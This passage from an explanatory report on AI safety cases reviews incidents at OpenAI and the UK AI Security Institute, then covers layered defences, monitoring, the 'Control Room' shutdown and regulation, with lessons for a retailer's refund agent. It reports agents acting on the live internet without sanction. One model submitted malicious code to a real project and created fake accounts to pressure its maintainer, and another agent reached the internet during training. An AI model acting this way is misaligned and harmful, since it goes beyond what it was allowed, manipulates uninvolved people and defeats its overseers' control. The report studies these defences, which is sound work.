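- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It repaired the affected service and resumed the evaluations. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the team had seen in May.
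- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation runs.

OpenAI has since admitted that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

An even earlier warning came months before the incident, when two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives ignored the warning and replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees' warning challenged a different assumption, that monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. An automatic indicator may not reveal that the monitoring itself is inadequate, so a written warning from staff should count as an indicator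 too. The retailer could set the limit at one warning and require a written answer within a week from a director who is not responsible for the launch date.

The other incident happened between 25 and 28 July, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could attack a simulated network. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts (quoted in Willison, *Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the affected runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

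The false assumption here would have been "The model will act only against the simulated network." AISI had deliberately turned internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, so little besides the model's restraint protected the maintainer. So Premise 2, that every path to harm crosses at least two layers, was probably false before the test began. A table of paths and layers, like the retailer's, could have shown this without measurements.

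An indicator might still have shortened the incident. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began. The test allowed internet access, so a limit of zero outside connections would have been useless. AISI would have needed an alarm for something narrower, such as an agent creating an account or submitting code on a site outside the exercise. AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. It no longer provides open internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

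### OpenAI's defences from training to deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current system, which has four kinds of defence: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it in a restricted environment called a sandbox, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it so that people can respond.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains how the balance between the defences changes as a model moves through three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that a model's training can yet prevent harm by itself. When employees start to use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation then provides much less protection, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training, automatic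 classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it also investigates suspicious users. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. This is a sensible way to handle expiry, since evidence about an isolated model is of little use for judging one that can read the company's messages.

OpenAI says it wants the remaining layers to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene if one layer fails. Only prevention supports the kind of single-failure claim that the retailer makes. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it before the harm happens.

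On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the run. A month earlier, the company had announced that it would halt any flagged process unless staff could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Either that rule did not yet cover the run or it did not work as intended. After the incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

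Under the system described in November, the run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop research models through a central "Control Room", which cuts off their output within 35 seconds of the instruction. If the Control Room becomes unavailable, the frontier models stop.

The retailer should copy that last feature. If the rule layer crashes, the payment tool should block all payments until the layer is running again. Customers would complain within minutes, alerting the retailer to the failure. The retailer still needs the daily tests, because this safeguard does not catch a rule layer that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

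The November account explains what each defence is for. A safety case, which OpenAI treats as an aspiration in its September guidelines, would also have to set an accepted level of harm for each stage and show how much the remaining layers catch when one fails.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most capable models to keep their safety documents up to date. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the same of those who sign it. Signing is voluntary and is a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

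OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both. It reviews the framework at least every 12 months and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also keeps a risk report on each model covered by the EU rules. It updates a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks, such as further training, a riskier use within OpenAI's systems or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It may decide against one if, for example, the model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

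OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. These conditions resemble the list of assumptions in a dynamic safety case, but the framework does not attach an indicator, a limit and an action to each one. The retailer would gain little from these documents because they concern harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and because six months between checks is as long as the retailer's whole claim lasts.

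Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a safety argument from a company that only uses a model. The EU AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them and provide human oversight, but that category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not retail refunds. Data protection law in Britain and the EU comes closer, because it requires organisations to assess the impact of any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk, and to review the assessment when the risk changes. This might apply to the retailer's customer records, but the assessment does not have to show that the defences hold when one layer fails.

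DCB0160, the health IT standard for English hospitals, is still the clearest example of a rule that requires deployers to produce a safety case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require deployers to secure the systems they control, but this is only a proposal and it concerns security. For now, the retailer's board has to impose on itself the duty to update the safety case. It could do this by making the agent's permission to issue refunds and send emails expire on 30 June unless someone outside the project has reviewed and renewed the safety case.
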